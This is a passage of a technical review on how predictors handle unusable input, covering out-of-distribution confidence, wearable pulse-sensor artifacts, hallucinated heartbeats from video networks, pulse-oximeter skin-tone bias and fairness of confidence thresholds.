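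The comparison also leaves out the maximum class probability and other scores that need only one run of the classifier. These were the hardest to beat in FD-Shifts, and they would remove most of the filter's energy advantage. One run uses about 1.75 millijoules, less than the filter system used in any of the four tests.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which one worked best on the test recordings, so their results show how well each score can rank inputs but not whether a threshold set in advance would work. They also tested several filters on ECGs with natural noise, recorded from people outside the training data during daily activities. All the filters detected unusable windows well, with AUCs of about 0.97 or higher. The classifier had nothing to diagnose in that dataset, so they couldn't test its confidence there.

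## Confident answers on unusable input

A predictor can give a confident answer even when the input contains no information about the question. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs has to divide all of its probability between cat and dog, even when it is shown a photograph of an airplane. An even split would indicate that it has no basis for an answer, but ordinary training doesn't reward this because it rewards separating the training examples, and none of them is an airplane.

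Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this example to argue that confidence doesn't measure whether an input is familiar. The network has learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, and if the airplane has some of them, the network may label it with high confidence. Suppose a clear photo of a cat gets a raw score of 9 for cat and 4 for dog, while the airplane, which has no fur or eyes, gets only 2 and −3. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 5 for both pictures, so the network is 99.3% confident in "cat" each time. The airplane's low raw scores were a sign that neither class applied, which may be why the highest raw score, or maximum logit, did better than the class probability on new classes in the FD-Shifts benchmark.

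For many networks, confidence can even grow as the input moves away from the training data. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, computes a linear function within each of many regions. Some of these regions extend forever. If someone keeps multiplying an input by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one such region, where the gap between two raw scores grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes, the confidence is then

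$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha d+c)}},$$

where $d$ and $c$ are constants and $d$ is positive for the winning class. With $d=1$ and $c=0$, confidence is 73% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=5$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for almost any starting input under a mild condition. A confidence threshold can't catch these inputs, because their confidence approaches 100%.

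The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, and many pulse networks first rescale every window to a standard size, so the theorem doesn't directly predict what a camera or watch will do. Changing the network can also remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class receives nearly all the probability as a ReLU network's input moves far from the training data.

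### Testing confidence and internal features

Li and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar images pass a confidence check, using 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, whether the confidence measure was the maximum class probability or one of several others computed from the raw scores. A measure that couldn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images would have passed 95% of both, so confidence carried some information, but for one group of images, striped textures, it was no better than chance.

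Confidence also fell on images that the networks should have recognised. A photograph of several known objects has more than one reasonable label, so the network splits its probability among them. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Training doesn't teach a network to compute features that its task doesn't require, which limits detectors that use the network's internal values, such as those based on the Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The internal values for dogs almost completely overlapped those for cats, because the task hadn't required telling them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance.

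A poor result like this could mean that the internal values lack the necessary information or that the detector uses them badly. To tell which, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the internal values of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance, so the oracle's performance estimates the best that any detector could do with those values. On a difficult set of new objects, the oracle's AUC was still more than 5 points short of perfect for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data. Strictly, this limits only detectors that draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible one might find information that the oracle misses.

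Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, mainly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in the internal values raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

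Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A classifier with access to unfamiliar examples had an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without that access closed the gap. The gap was small in one test on scanned documents, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier with access reached 0.985. Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. Another detector first scored 0.326 on the same documents, far below chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in its training data. The score rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed that class and retrained the network.

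The usual remedies only partly worked for Li and colleagues. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines. Training a different network to be uncertain on a large set of unrelated images improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Ensembles have a different limitation, because their members disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, they may all agree about the airplane.

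These results are strongest for new kinds of object, which no designer can list in advance. A wrist sensor fails in fewer ways, and engineers can include motion and poor contact in its training data. That should make it easier for a network to learn when a signal is unusable, but training on noisy recordings alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Simulated artifacts and atrial fibrillation

In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They trained both on wrist recordings from 34 cardiac rehabilitation patients, who were often physically active, and did not remove poor signals.

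One detector is a convolutional network that processes 25 seconds of the pulse signal directly. The other is a small network that takes seven measures of how irregular the time between pulses is, along with a signal quality index, which is the share of the recording in which pulses match a template well enough. Because the index is an input to the network rather than a separate check, it can affect the answer and the confidence but can't override either.

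For testing, the researchers simulated 10,000 clean signals with fibrillation and 10,000 without. They added artifacts of four types: device displacement, forearm motion, hand motion and poor contact. Each artifact lasted 4, 8 or 12 seconds, and the versions with artifacts brought the total to 260,000 signals. Device displacement, when the sensor shifts on the skin, produces the largest disturbance, up to ten times the size of a pulse.

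They flagged a decision as uncertain when conformal prediction, set to include the true class 90% of the time, returned both classes or neither. The table compares the share of decisions flagged with the share that were wrong. The share that were wrong is calculated here from the published sensitivity and specificity before any decisions were discarded.

| | Raw-signal network: wrong | Raw-signal network: flagged | Feature-based detector: wrong | Feature-based detector: flagged |
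|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artifact | 11% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Device displacement, 12 s | 38.5% | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Forearm motion, 12 s | 25% | 4% | 21% | 30% |
| Hand motion, 12 s | 20% | 4% | 20.5% | 28% |
| Poor contact, 12 s | 15.5% | 4% | 23% | 26% |

When the device was displaced, the raw-signal network's error rate more than tripled, but the share of decisions flagged as uncertain rose only from 3% to 6%. Even if every flagged decision was wrong, about 35% of the rest would still have been wrong. The artifact covered less than half of each recording, so some confident answers were justified, but far too few decisions were flagged.

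It's less clear what kind of mistake the network made. The paper reports that displacement reduced sensitivity by 0.52 and specificity by only 0.03, which means the network mostly missed fibrillation. That is hard to reconcile with its report that outputs for fibrillation recordings hardly changed, while many outputs for normal recordings moved towards fibrillation. The two drops may be swapped in the paper, but the error rates in its table would be the same either way.

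Discarding flagged decisions removed 6% to 12% of the raw-signal network's false positives and 36% to 64% of the feature-based detector's, across all artifact types and durations. Part of this difference arises because the feature-based detector discarded more decisions. The researchers didn't compare the detectors when both discarded the same share of decisions, and they don't report how many correct decisions or missed cases of fibrillation this removed.

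The experiment doesn't show whether the quality index explains the feature-based detector's greater caution, because the detectors also differ in their other inputs, their architecture and the range of their outputs. Training the feature-based detector with and without the index would test this. Sološenko and colleagues suggest that designers could also feed the index into a later layer of the raw-signal network, which would provide a second test.

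The output range alone can reverse the comparison. The raw-signal network never gave fibrillation a probability below 0.16, so it couldn't be highly confident that a rhythm was normal. When the researchers raised the conformal target from 90% to 95%, the raw-signal network flagged 27% of decisions on clean signals, while the feature-based detector flagged 2% and also flagged far fewer decisions under artifacts. When measured with Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty was higher for the raw-signal network under every artifact, although it changed less as artifacts grew longer.

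The conformal thresholds were calibrated on clean simulated signals, so the method's guarantee didn't cover corrupted ones. Calibrating on a realistic mixture of clean and corrupted signals might produce more useful flags. The artifacts were filtered random noise based on recordings from one wrist device, so they may not capture everything that happens during a run.

Sološenko and colleagues propose running both detectors and switching to the raw-signal network when the signal contains many artifacts and the feature-based detector is uncertain. Switching might help with poor contact, where the raw-signal network made fewer errors. But with long device displacement, it would often replace an uncertain answer with a more confident one from a less accurate detector.

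### A pulse where nobody is present

The problem can be harder to notice when a network outputs a waveform, because the network can turn an unusable input into a signal that looks good. In *Hallucinated Heartbeats*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2023) trained a network called RPNet to extract a pulse from face videos of people in interviews. When they gave it video filmed from a car in a city, with no face or visible skin in the selected area, RPNet still produced a realistic pulse. One beat had a dicrotic notch, the small dip that often follows the main peak of a real pulse wave.

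Every video in the original training data came from a living person, so the network was never trained to produce a flat line. Training rewarded it for matching a pulse waveform, and it learned what pulses usually look like as well as how to find them. Given a still photograph with random noise added, it behaved partly like a filter that keeps only frequencies near those of a heartbeat, which makes noise look like an unsteady rhythm. A default software setting that adds blank frames at the ends of each clip also created a false rhythm, even when the video never changed.

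A quality index computed on this output measures properties that the network has learned to produce. A high signal-to-noise ratio or template correlation shows only that the waveform is regular. Neither calculation uses the video, so neither can show whether the rhythm came from a face or from the network.

Speth and colleagues tested this with eight features of the output, including its signal-to-noise ratio, amplitude and peak spacing. They used these features to train two kinds of check. They trained a two-class check on real pulses and on the network's output for artificial videos without a pulse, such as still frames with noise or frames in random order. They trained a one-class check only on real pulses, and it rejected anything too different from them. The table shows the share of frames that each check classified correctly.

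| | Two-class check | One-class check |
|---|---|---|
| Real pulse: interviews | 98% | 52% |
| Real pulse: PURE dataset | 100% | 0.1% |
| Real pulse: UBFC dataset | 99% | 21% |
| No usable pulse: heavily compressed faces | 76% | 88% |
| Misleading pulse: patterned light on the face | 13% | 32% |
| No person: driving video | 0% | 100% |

The two-class check accepted every frame of the driving video. The one-class check rejected all of them, but it also rejected nearly every real pulse in PURE, a set of short recordings of ten people who sat still, talked or moved their heads. Its success on the driving video therefore has little practical use.

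The two-class check worked better on the driving video when it used the output of CHROM, a simple colour formula, instead of the network's. It caught 96.5% of the driving frames, perhaps because a fixed formula hasn't learned what a pulse should look like. But it caught only 2% of the heavily compressed frames. Checking the original video for a face would also catch the driving footage, but not a realistic mask or a still photograph.

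Speth and colleagues then retrained RPNet with pulseless videos and penalised it for producing a rhythm on them. The best version raised the two-class check's overall accuracy only from 73.7% to 75.8%, and the check still accepted every frame of driving video. With two other versions, the check caught 43% and 45% of those frames on average, but the results varied widely between training runs and it rejected more real pulses. One of these versions also raised the heart rate error on the interview videos from 3.4 to 7.0 bpm. Training on some unusable inputs didn't prepare the network for a very different one, just as the extra class failed to catch hamsters.

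Speth and colleagues expect this problem only in video networks that combine information over time. A network that estimates each change in the pulse from one pair of neighbouring frames can't build a rhythm across several seconds, although they didn't test this.

Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, found that deepfake detectors designed to look for a pulse, which generated faces supposedly lack, can be accurate without using a heartbeat. A classifier reading the CHROM signal separated real videos from generated talking faces with an AUC of 0.998, but it did equally well with the background of the picture. Adding an artificial pulse to the fake signals left 97.5% of them classified as fake. Detectors trained on one video collection also labelled more than 99% of the real videos in another as fake, so adding one to a system would be a poor way to check for a living person.

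General-purpose models can make a similar mistake when an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images they hadn't attached. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret a missing ECG, its common diagnoses included a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A program could prevent this error by checking whether the upload succeeded. The model's internal states may also help detect it, since *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answering without an image leaves a recoverable trace in them.

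### Designs in which confidence falls

Confidence does seem to fall on noisy signals in some systems. In *Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters*, Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates heart rate and other measures of heart function from PPG. They tested it on recordings from 128 surgical patients and displayed the twelve segments with the highest predicted uncertainty about heart rate. All twelve were visibly noisy, while the twelve with the lowest uncertainty were clean.

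The model computes its uncertainty in two stages. A network trained on real recordings first generates ten plausible blood pressure waveforms for the PPG segment. A second network, trained on about 32,000 simulated waveforms, then draws 20 possible heart rates from each one. The model reports the average of the 200 values as its heart rate estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.

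This design may respond to noise better because it generates several pressure waveforms that could explain the signal, whereas RPNet returns only one. A clean pulse fits a narrow range of waveforms, while a corrupted one may fit many with different heart rates. Each generated waveform might look healthy, as RPNet's invented pulse did, but the differences among their heart rates would reveal the problem. The second network was also trained on simulations with added noise, so it had examples of how noise makes heart rate harder to determine.

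Palumbo and colleagues didn't test these explanations by removing one part at a time. Noise in the training data can't be a sufficient explanation, because the raw-signal fibrillation network also learned from recordings that included poor signals. Sampling many waveforms won't help if they all contain the same mistake, such as a runner's step rate. The 24 segments came from the two extremes, so they don't show how well the uncertainty ranks segments in between. The researchers also didn't compare the uncertainty with a quality index or measure how much the error falls when the model withholds its least certain answers.

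There is broader evidence that networks' predictions can become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards the best constant answer, which is the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. For networks trained to predict a variance, the predicted variance rose, indicating greater uncertainty.

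Kang and colleagues trace this to the network's internal values, which tend to shrink in the later layers when an input is unfamiliar. The output then depends mostly on the constants the network adds at each layer, which often produce something close to the best constant answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs that become larger and larger, because rotation, blur and noise don't usually make an input enormous. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network, and can't yet predict exactly when the pattern will hold.

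A network that falls back on the best constant answer will have low confidence only if that answer is uncertain. If half the training recordings show fibrillation, a network that gets no information from a ruined signal should give each class about 50%. But if 95% of the recordings are normal, the same fallback gives 95% confidence in "normal", which would pass a 90% threshold.

Designers can choose a safer fallback. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining earns 0, so a network that falls back on predicting these average rewards will abstain.

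## Wrong answers on clean-looking input, and sound input refused

An input-only check can reject a missing image or an empty video frame even when the predictor is confident, but it also makes two kinds of error. It passes some inputs that look clean but lead to a wrong answer, and it refuses some that look bad but that the predictor would have handled. A stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, so to reduce both, a designer has to change what the check measures.

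### Movement that looks like a pulse

Suppose a woman with a heart rate of 84 bpm walks at 108 steps a minute, and the movement makes a wave in her wrist signal three times as tall as the one from her pulse. Power grows with the square of height, so the movement has nine times the power of the pulse. An algorithm that picks the strongest frequency reports 108 bpm, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at that frequency is about 9.5 decibels (dB). *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) used a similar formula and found a median SNR of 9.0 dB in 499 people standing still with one arm hanging down. The wrong reading would therefore get a slightly better score than a typical real pulse in that posture.

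A fixed filter can't separate motion noise from the pulse signal, because body movements produce frequencies from 0.1 to 20 Hz, according to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*.

Engineers call this kind of mistake signal crossover. In *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, walking significantly increased the error of every device tested except the Apple Watch 4. Typing also increased errors, in several devices almost as much as walking. Walking tended to push the reported heart rate up, and typing to push it down. Most devices were more accurate during deep breathing than at rest, even though breathing is also rhythmic, probably because people breathe far more slowly than their hearts beat.

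An accelerometer helps because it records the movement but not the pulse. In the simplest design, the system abstains when the strongest frequency in the optical signal matches the strongest one in the accelerometer signal. An adaptive filter tries to rescue the reading instead. With $x_n$ for the optical signal and $a_n$ for the accelerometer signal, it computes

$$e_n=x_n-\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_k\,a_{n-k}$$

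and keeps adjusting the weights $w_k$ to make $e_n$ as small as possible on average. The accelerometer signal can account for the movement but not for the pulse, so the pulse remains in $e_n$. Alzahrani, Hu and Azorin-Peris (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Physiological Monitoring with a Wearable Opto-Electronic Patch Sensor*, used an accelerometer as a movement reference in this way and reported good agreement with reference heart rates, though in only 16 healthy people.

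Both designs have trouble when step rate and heart rate coincide. If a runner takes 160 steps a minute with a heart rate of 160 bpm, the comparison rejects a correct reading and the filter may subtract the pulse along with the movement. The system then has to rely on the heart rate from a few seconds earlier. Typing may cause a different problem, because the tendons move under the sensor while the wrist and its accelerometer stay almost still.

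Software can track the position of the face on camera and use that as the movement signal in place of a head-mounted accelerometer. If someone nods once a second and the heart rate estimate is 60 bpm, the match is a good reason to abstain.

Current devices can measure heart rate accurately during exercise. *Accuracy of heart rate measurement using AirPods Pro 3* reports an average error of about 2 bpm on a treadmill. But such results don't necessarily carry over to patients. *Analysis of a Medically Certified, Wrist-Worn Sensor* found that even a device certified for medical use had poor accuracy during moderate activity in people with heart failure or coronary artery disease.

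### When the quality score hardly falls

A second sensor that also measures the heartbeat can take over when the first one fails, if the system can detect the failure. Krishnan and Janakiraman (2026) tested this in *CardioFusion-AI* with simulated eight-second windows of ECG and PPG. They damaged each signal at three levels of severity, or replaced it with noise to imitate a sensor that had lost contact. Their quality index was similar to that of Orphanidou and colleagues, with a template score and a test for plausible beats.

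The average quality score of the PPG signal fell only from 0.995 with no damage to 0.952 with severe damage, still well above Orphanidou and colleagues' passing threshold of 0.86. The score fell to 0.05 when the sensor lost contact completely. Even then, 14% of the PPG windows passed the plausibility test, as did 27% of the ECG windows without a heartbeat, although there were only about 20 windows of each.

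The small drop in the score is only partly a failure of the index. A network that used PPG alone had an average error of 1.5 bpm on clean windows and 1.9 bpm on damaged ones, so the damage hardly affected its heart rate estimates. If the score had fallen sharply, the system would have refused many windows needlessly. The same score could be badly misleading for blood pressure estimates, which require a cleaner pulse signal.

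Krishnan and Janakiraman also gave the quality scores to a network that sets each sensor's weight. When the PPG sensor lost contact, the network relied on the ECG and had an error of 1.6 bpm, compared with 5.8 bpm for a network that always weighted the two sensors equally. But when both signals were present and at least one was damaged, the weights hardly followed the quality scores (a correlation of 0.10). The researchers trained each design only five times, and the differences they tested between the best designs weren't statistically significant.

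### A clean waveform with a biased reading

Pulse oximeters can give a wrong reading from a signal that has nothing visibly wrong with it. An oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through the skin. It measures the pulsating part (AC) and the steady part (DC) of each signal and computes

$$R=\frac{\text{AC}_{\text{red}}/\text{DC}_{\text{red}}}{\text{AC}_{\text{infrared}}/\text{DC}_{\text{infrared}}}.$$

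The device then converts $R$ to an oxygen saturation, using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to measurements from volunteers. Dividing by the steady part should cancel the effect of skin pigment, but it only partly does. If the curve is slightly wrong for someone with dark skin, the reading can be too high even when the waveform is tall, regular and free of noise.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. It defined hidden low oxygen as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the study found this in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. A doctor who sees a reading of 92% may send a patient with hidden low oxygen home.

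Later studies mostly agree. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. The oximeters read too high by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in white children. A small difference in average bias therefore accompanied a much larger relative difference in dangerous errors. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that evidence on how this affects their treatment and health is too limited for firm conclusions.

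Subtracting a fixed amount from each reading wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that readings from Black patients were also less consistent. When a blood sample had recently confirmed an oximeter reading, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for a white patient but less so for a Black patient.

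No test of the waveform can catch this error, because the fault is in the conversion from $R$ to oxygen. In the terms of Guérin and colleagues, the input is out of model scope but not unusual. A device could estimate skin tone and widen its stated uncertainty for darker skin. That check would be predictor-aware, because its designers would first need to know how large the device's errors are at each skin tone.

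Regulators have concentrated on testing the devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter accuracy. In January 2025 it published nonbinding draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test medical oximeters on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter of them in the darkest of three skin tone groups. Its 2013 guidance had recommended a minimum of ten people.

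### Why a model of normal input can prefer foreign input

Designers can't write a rule for every kind of bad input. One alternative is to learn what normal input looks like and refuse everything else. A density model estimates how concentrated normal data is around each possible input, and the system abstains when this density is low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that density can fail completely as a way to detect unfamiliar input. They trained a density model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of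 a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers higher density, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers, however, didn't give the photographs higher density.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a training picture follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model learns this perfectly. Foreign data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Their average log density is therefore higher than that of the training data by 0.375 per number, or about 1,150 per picture.

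Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for real images. If $p$ is the model's density, $p^*$ the training distribution and $q$ a foreign distribution with the same mean, then

$$E_q[\log p]-E_{p^*}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $\Sigma$ stands for the covariance of each distribution and $\nabla^2\log p$ for the curvature of the log density at the mean. The curvature is negative near a peak. House numbers vary less than the photographs in all three colour channels, so the difference in covariance is negative too, and the product is positive. The researchers could prove this only for a simplified version of Glow. In line with the explanation, reducing the contrast of images raised their density.

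A model can assign high density to a kind of input that it would almost never generate. In the bell curve example, almost all of the training data lie about 55 units from the centre and the foreign data lie about 28 units from it. The density is higher at 28, but the region there is so much smaller that the model would almost never generate an example from it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the failure to this combination of high density and small volume, which arises when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, and proposes measuring the volume as well as the density.

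A more accurate density model won't necessarily be better at detecting foreign inputs. Li and colleagues point out that whether an input is more likely to come from somewhere else depends on the ratio of two densities, and the model estimates only one of them. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values separates the two with an AUC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the data very badly but reaches 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more foreign.

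The preference for simple input seems to be general. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that several very different networks gave higher density to smoother, more compressible images, even within a single test set. When the researchers trained Glow on just one photograph, chosen from among the most complex, the model still ranked the test images much as the fully trained version did (correlations of 0.84 and 0.89). One network, DINOv2, didn't follow the pattern on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it was built for much larger images.

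A density model trained on clean pulse-sensor signals might give its highest scores to artifacts such as a flat line or a smooth arm swing, because they are simpler than a real pulse. This is an extrapolation from images, and pulse signals could behave differently.

Density models do much better on data with few measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested one on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUC was 0.86, higher than any of the 13 other methods achieved. They counted a result as counterintuitive only if most other methods did clearly better, and no dataset met that definition. On one dataset the density model did worse than chance, but so did most of the other methods. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer measurements and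 weaker correlations between them. A density model might therefore work better on a handful of quality measures than on the hundreds of closely related samples in a raw pulse window.

### When the heartbeat is irregular

The opposite error is to refuse a signal the predictor could have used. Many quality indices treat regularity as a sign of quality, so people with irregular heartbeats are especially likely to have good readings rejected.

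In atrial fibrillation, the time between beats changes constantly. After a short gap the heart has had less time to fill, so the next pulse is smaller. The pulses in a window therefore differ in length and height, which lowers their correlation with a template. Their power also spreads over many frequencies, which lowers the SNR. If a patient has intervals of 0.5 and 1.15 seconds, their ratio is 2.3, above the limit of 2.2 set by Orphanidou and colleagues, even if the software has found every beat and the average heart rate is correct. Charlton and colleagues show a real wrist signal with clear, detailed pulses that got a low SNR because the rhythm was irregular.

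At Turku University Hospital in Finland, Zhao and colleagues recorded 49 heart patients, 14 of them with atrial fibrillation, for about a day each, using a wrist sensor and an ECG. Annotators marked the quality of all 1,009 hours by hand. A stretch counted as good only if the annotator could identify its peaks, but the peaks didn't have to be regular. The researchers chose five quality measures from a list of 15 and used them to train seven kinds of classifier on 25 patients. They tested the classifiers on the other 24 patients and on 14 intensive-care recordings from the public MIMIC-IV database.

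The AUC reached 96.1% on the Turku patients and 90.6% on MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV figure is for the best of the seven classifiers on 30-second segments, and the average was 86.1%. With 60-second segments, the classifiers averaged 95.4% for patients with a regular rhythm and 92.9% for those with atrial fibrillation. The gap was wider for one of the five measures, a form of template matching. On the training patients, its AUC was 91.0% for regular rhythms but only 79.7% for atrial fibrillation. Combining it with the other measures made up for most of this weakness.

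This study doesn't establish whether atrial fibrillation makes the signal itself worse. In the test set, annotators marked 50% of the signal as bad in patients with atrial fibrillation and 40% in the others. In the training set the order was reversed, with 37% for atrial fibrillation and 46% for regular rhythms. One set had only eight patients with atrial fibrillation and the other had six, so differences between individuals could easily explain both results. The researchers also didn't measure how well the annotators agreed.

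This study measured heart rate errors, which many studies of signal quality do not. The table shows the average error in bpm. The interval filter removes beats when the time between them changes too much from one beat to the next.

| | Regular rhythm | Atrial fibrillation | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing rejected | 12.6 | 23.9 | 4.2 |
| Classifier rejects bad segments | 8.3 | 17.5 | 3.8 |
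| Annotators reject bad segments | 8.0 | 18.1 | 3.2 |
| Interval filter only | 7.3 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Classifier and interval filter | 6.9 | 11.1 | 3.5 |

The classifier did about as well as the annotators, so better agreement with human labels would hardly lower the error. In atrial fibrillation, the average error was still about 18 bpm on segments in which people could see the beats. Most of that error probably comes from the heart rate algorithm, and a stricter quality check wouldn't fix it. Some may come from the ECG reference, since the researchers suspect that badly placed patches caused a few very large errors.

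The interval filter halved the error for patients with atrial fibrillation, but only by removing the irregularity that defines the condition. Far fewer readings from these patients remained after both filters. Across all patients, getting the average error below 5 bpm meant discarding 55% to 65% of the signal.

A better check would distinguish unreadable signals from irregular ones. It could compare two beat detectors and use an accelerometer, since neither their agreement nor the accelerometer's reading depends on evenly spaced beats. If both suggest the beats are real, the device can report an irregular rhythm, which may be what the doctor wants to know.

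### Posture, arm height and skin tone

Healthy people can also lose readings for reasons unrelated to whether the predictor would be right. Charlton and colleagues measured three quality indices in 1,142 people who were lying, sitting or standing still. The table shows the medians for the 499 people recorded in every position.

| | SNR (dB) | Template correlation | Perfusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
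| Lying down | 18.6 | 0.99 | 0.76% |
| Sitting, hand at heart height | 15.5 | 0.95 | 0.38% |
| Sitting, hand in lap | 13.7 | 0.93 | 0.31% |
| Sitting, arm hanging | 10.5 | 0.85 | 0.20% |
| Standing, hand at heart height | 16.6 | 0.96 | 0.49% |
| Standing, arm hanging | 9.0 | 0.82 | 0.18% |

A device that required a template correlation of 0.86 would refuse more than half of the recordings made with the arm hanging down, although nobody was exercising. The study didn't measure heart rate errors, so we don't know how many of these refusals would have been justified. The three indices also agreed poorly, with none explaining more than 36% of the variation in another, so the choice of index partly determines who gets a reading.

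The effect of skin tone was smaller and less certain. At a fixed level of returning light, each step towards darker skin on a six-step scale lowered the SNR by 0.5 dB in one part of the dataset and 0.8 dB in the other, and only the second result was statistically significant. By comparison, raising a hanging arm to heart height added about 6.7 dB. When Charlton and colleagues let the light level vary, darker skin was associated with a higher SNR in the first part and no clear difference in the second. They conclude that adjusting the brightness of the sensor's light can help maintain signal quality across skin tones.

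Before it refuses an input, a device can brighten its light, as the Apple Watch does, or tell the wearer to raise the arm and try again.

Only 33 of the 1,142 people were recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types, so the estimates for them are rough. Such underrepresentation is common. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, 2026) reviewed 186 tests of consumer wearables. Only 35 reported skin type, and in those the median share of participants with the two darkest types was 0%. About three-quarters of the 186 tests studied healthy people, and 81 excluded people with cardiovascular disease. Few of them could therefore show whether a device rejects too many readings from people with dark skin or heart disease.

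### Confidence thresholds can widen the gap between groups

Using the predictor's confidence instead of a signal quality index doesn't make refusals fair. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain why using the margin, which is the predictor's confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes answers with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ helps a group whose margins are mostly positive, but it can remove right answers faster than wrong ones in a group whose margins are mostly negative.

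Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor is right for 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. With a threshold of 1, the system answers for 62% of the larger group, and 98% of those answers are right. It answers for only 33% of the smaller group, and its accuracy on those answers is 32%, down from 40% without the threshold.

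Jones and colleagues found milder versions of this in real data. They tested five datasets in which a network can learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but in a hair-colour recognition task, accuracy for the worst-off group fell steadily. In a language task, halving the share of inputs the network answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst.

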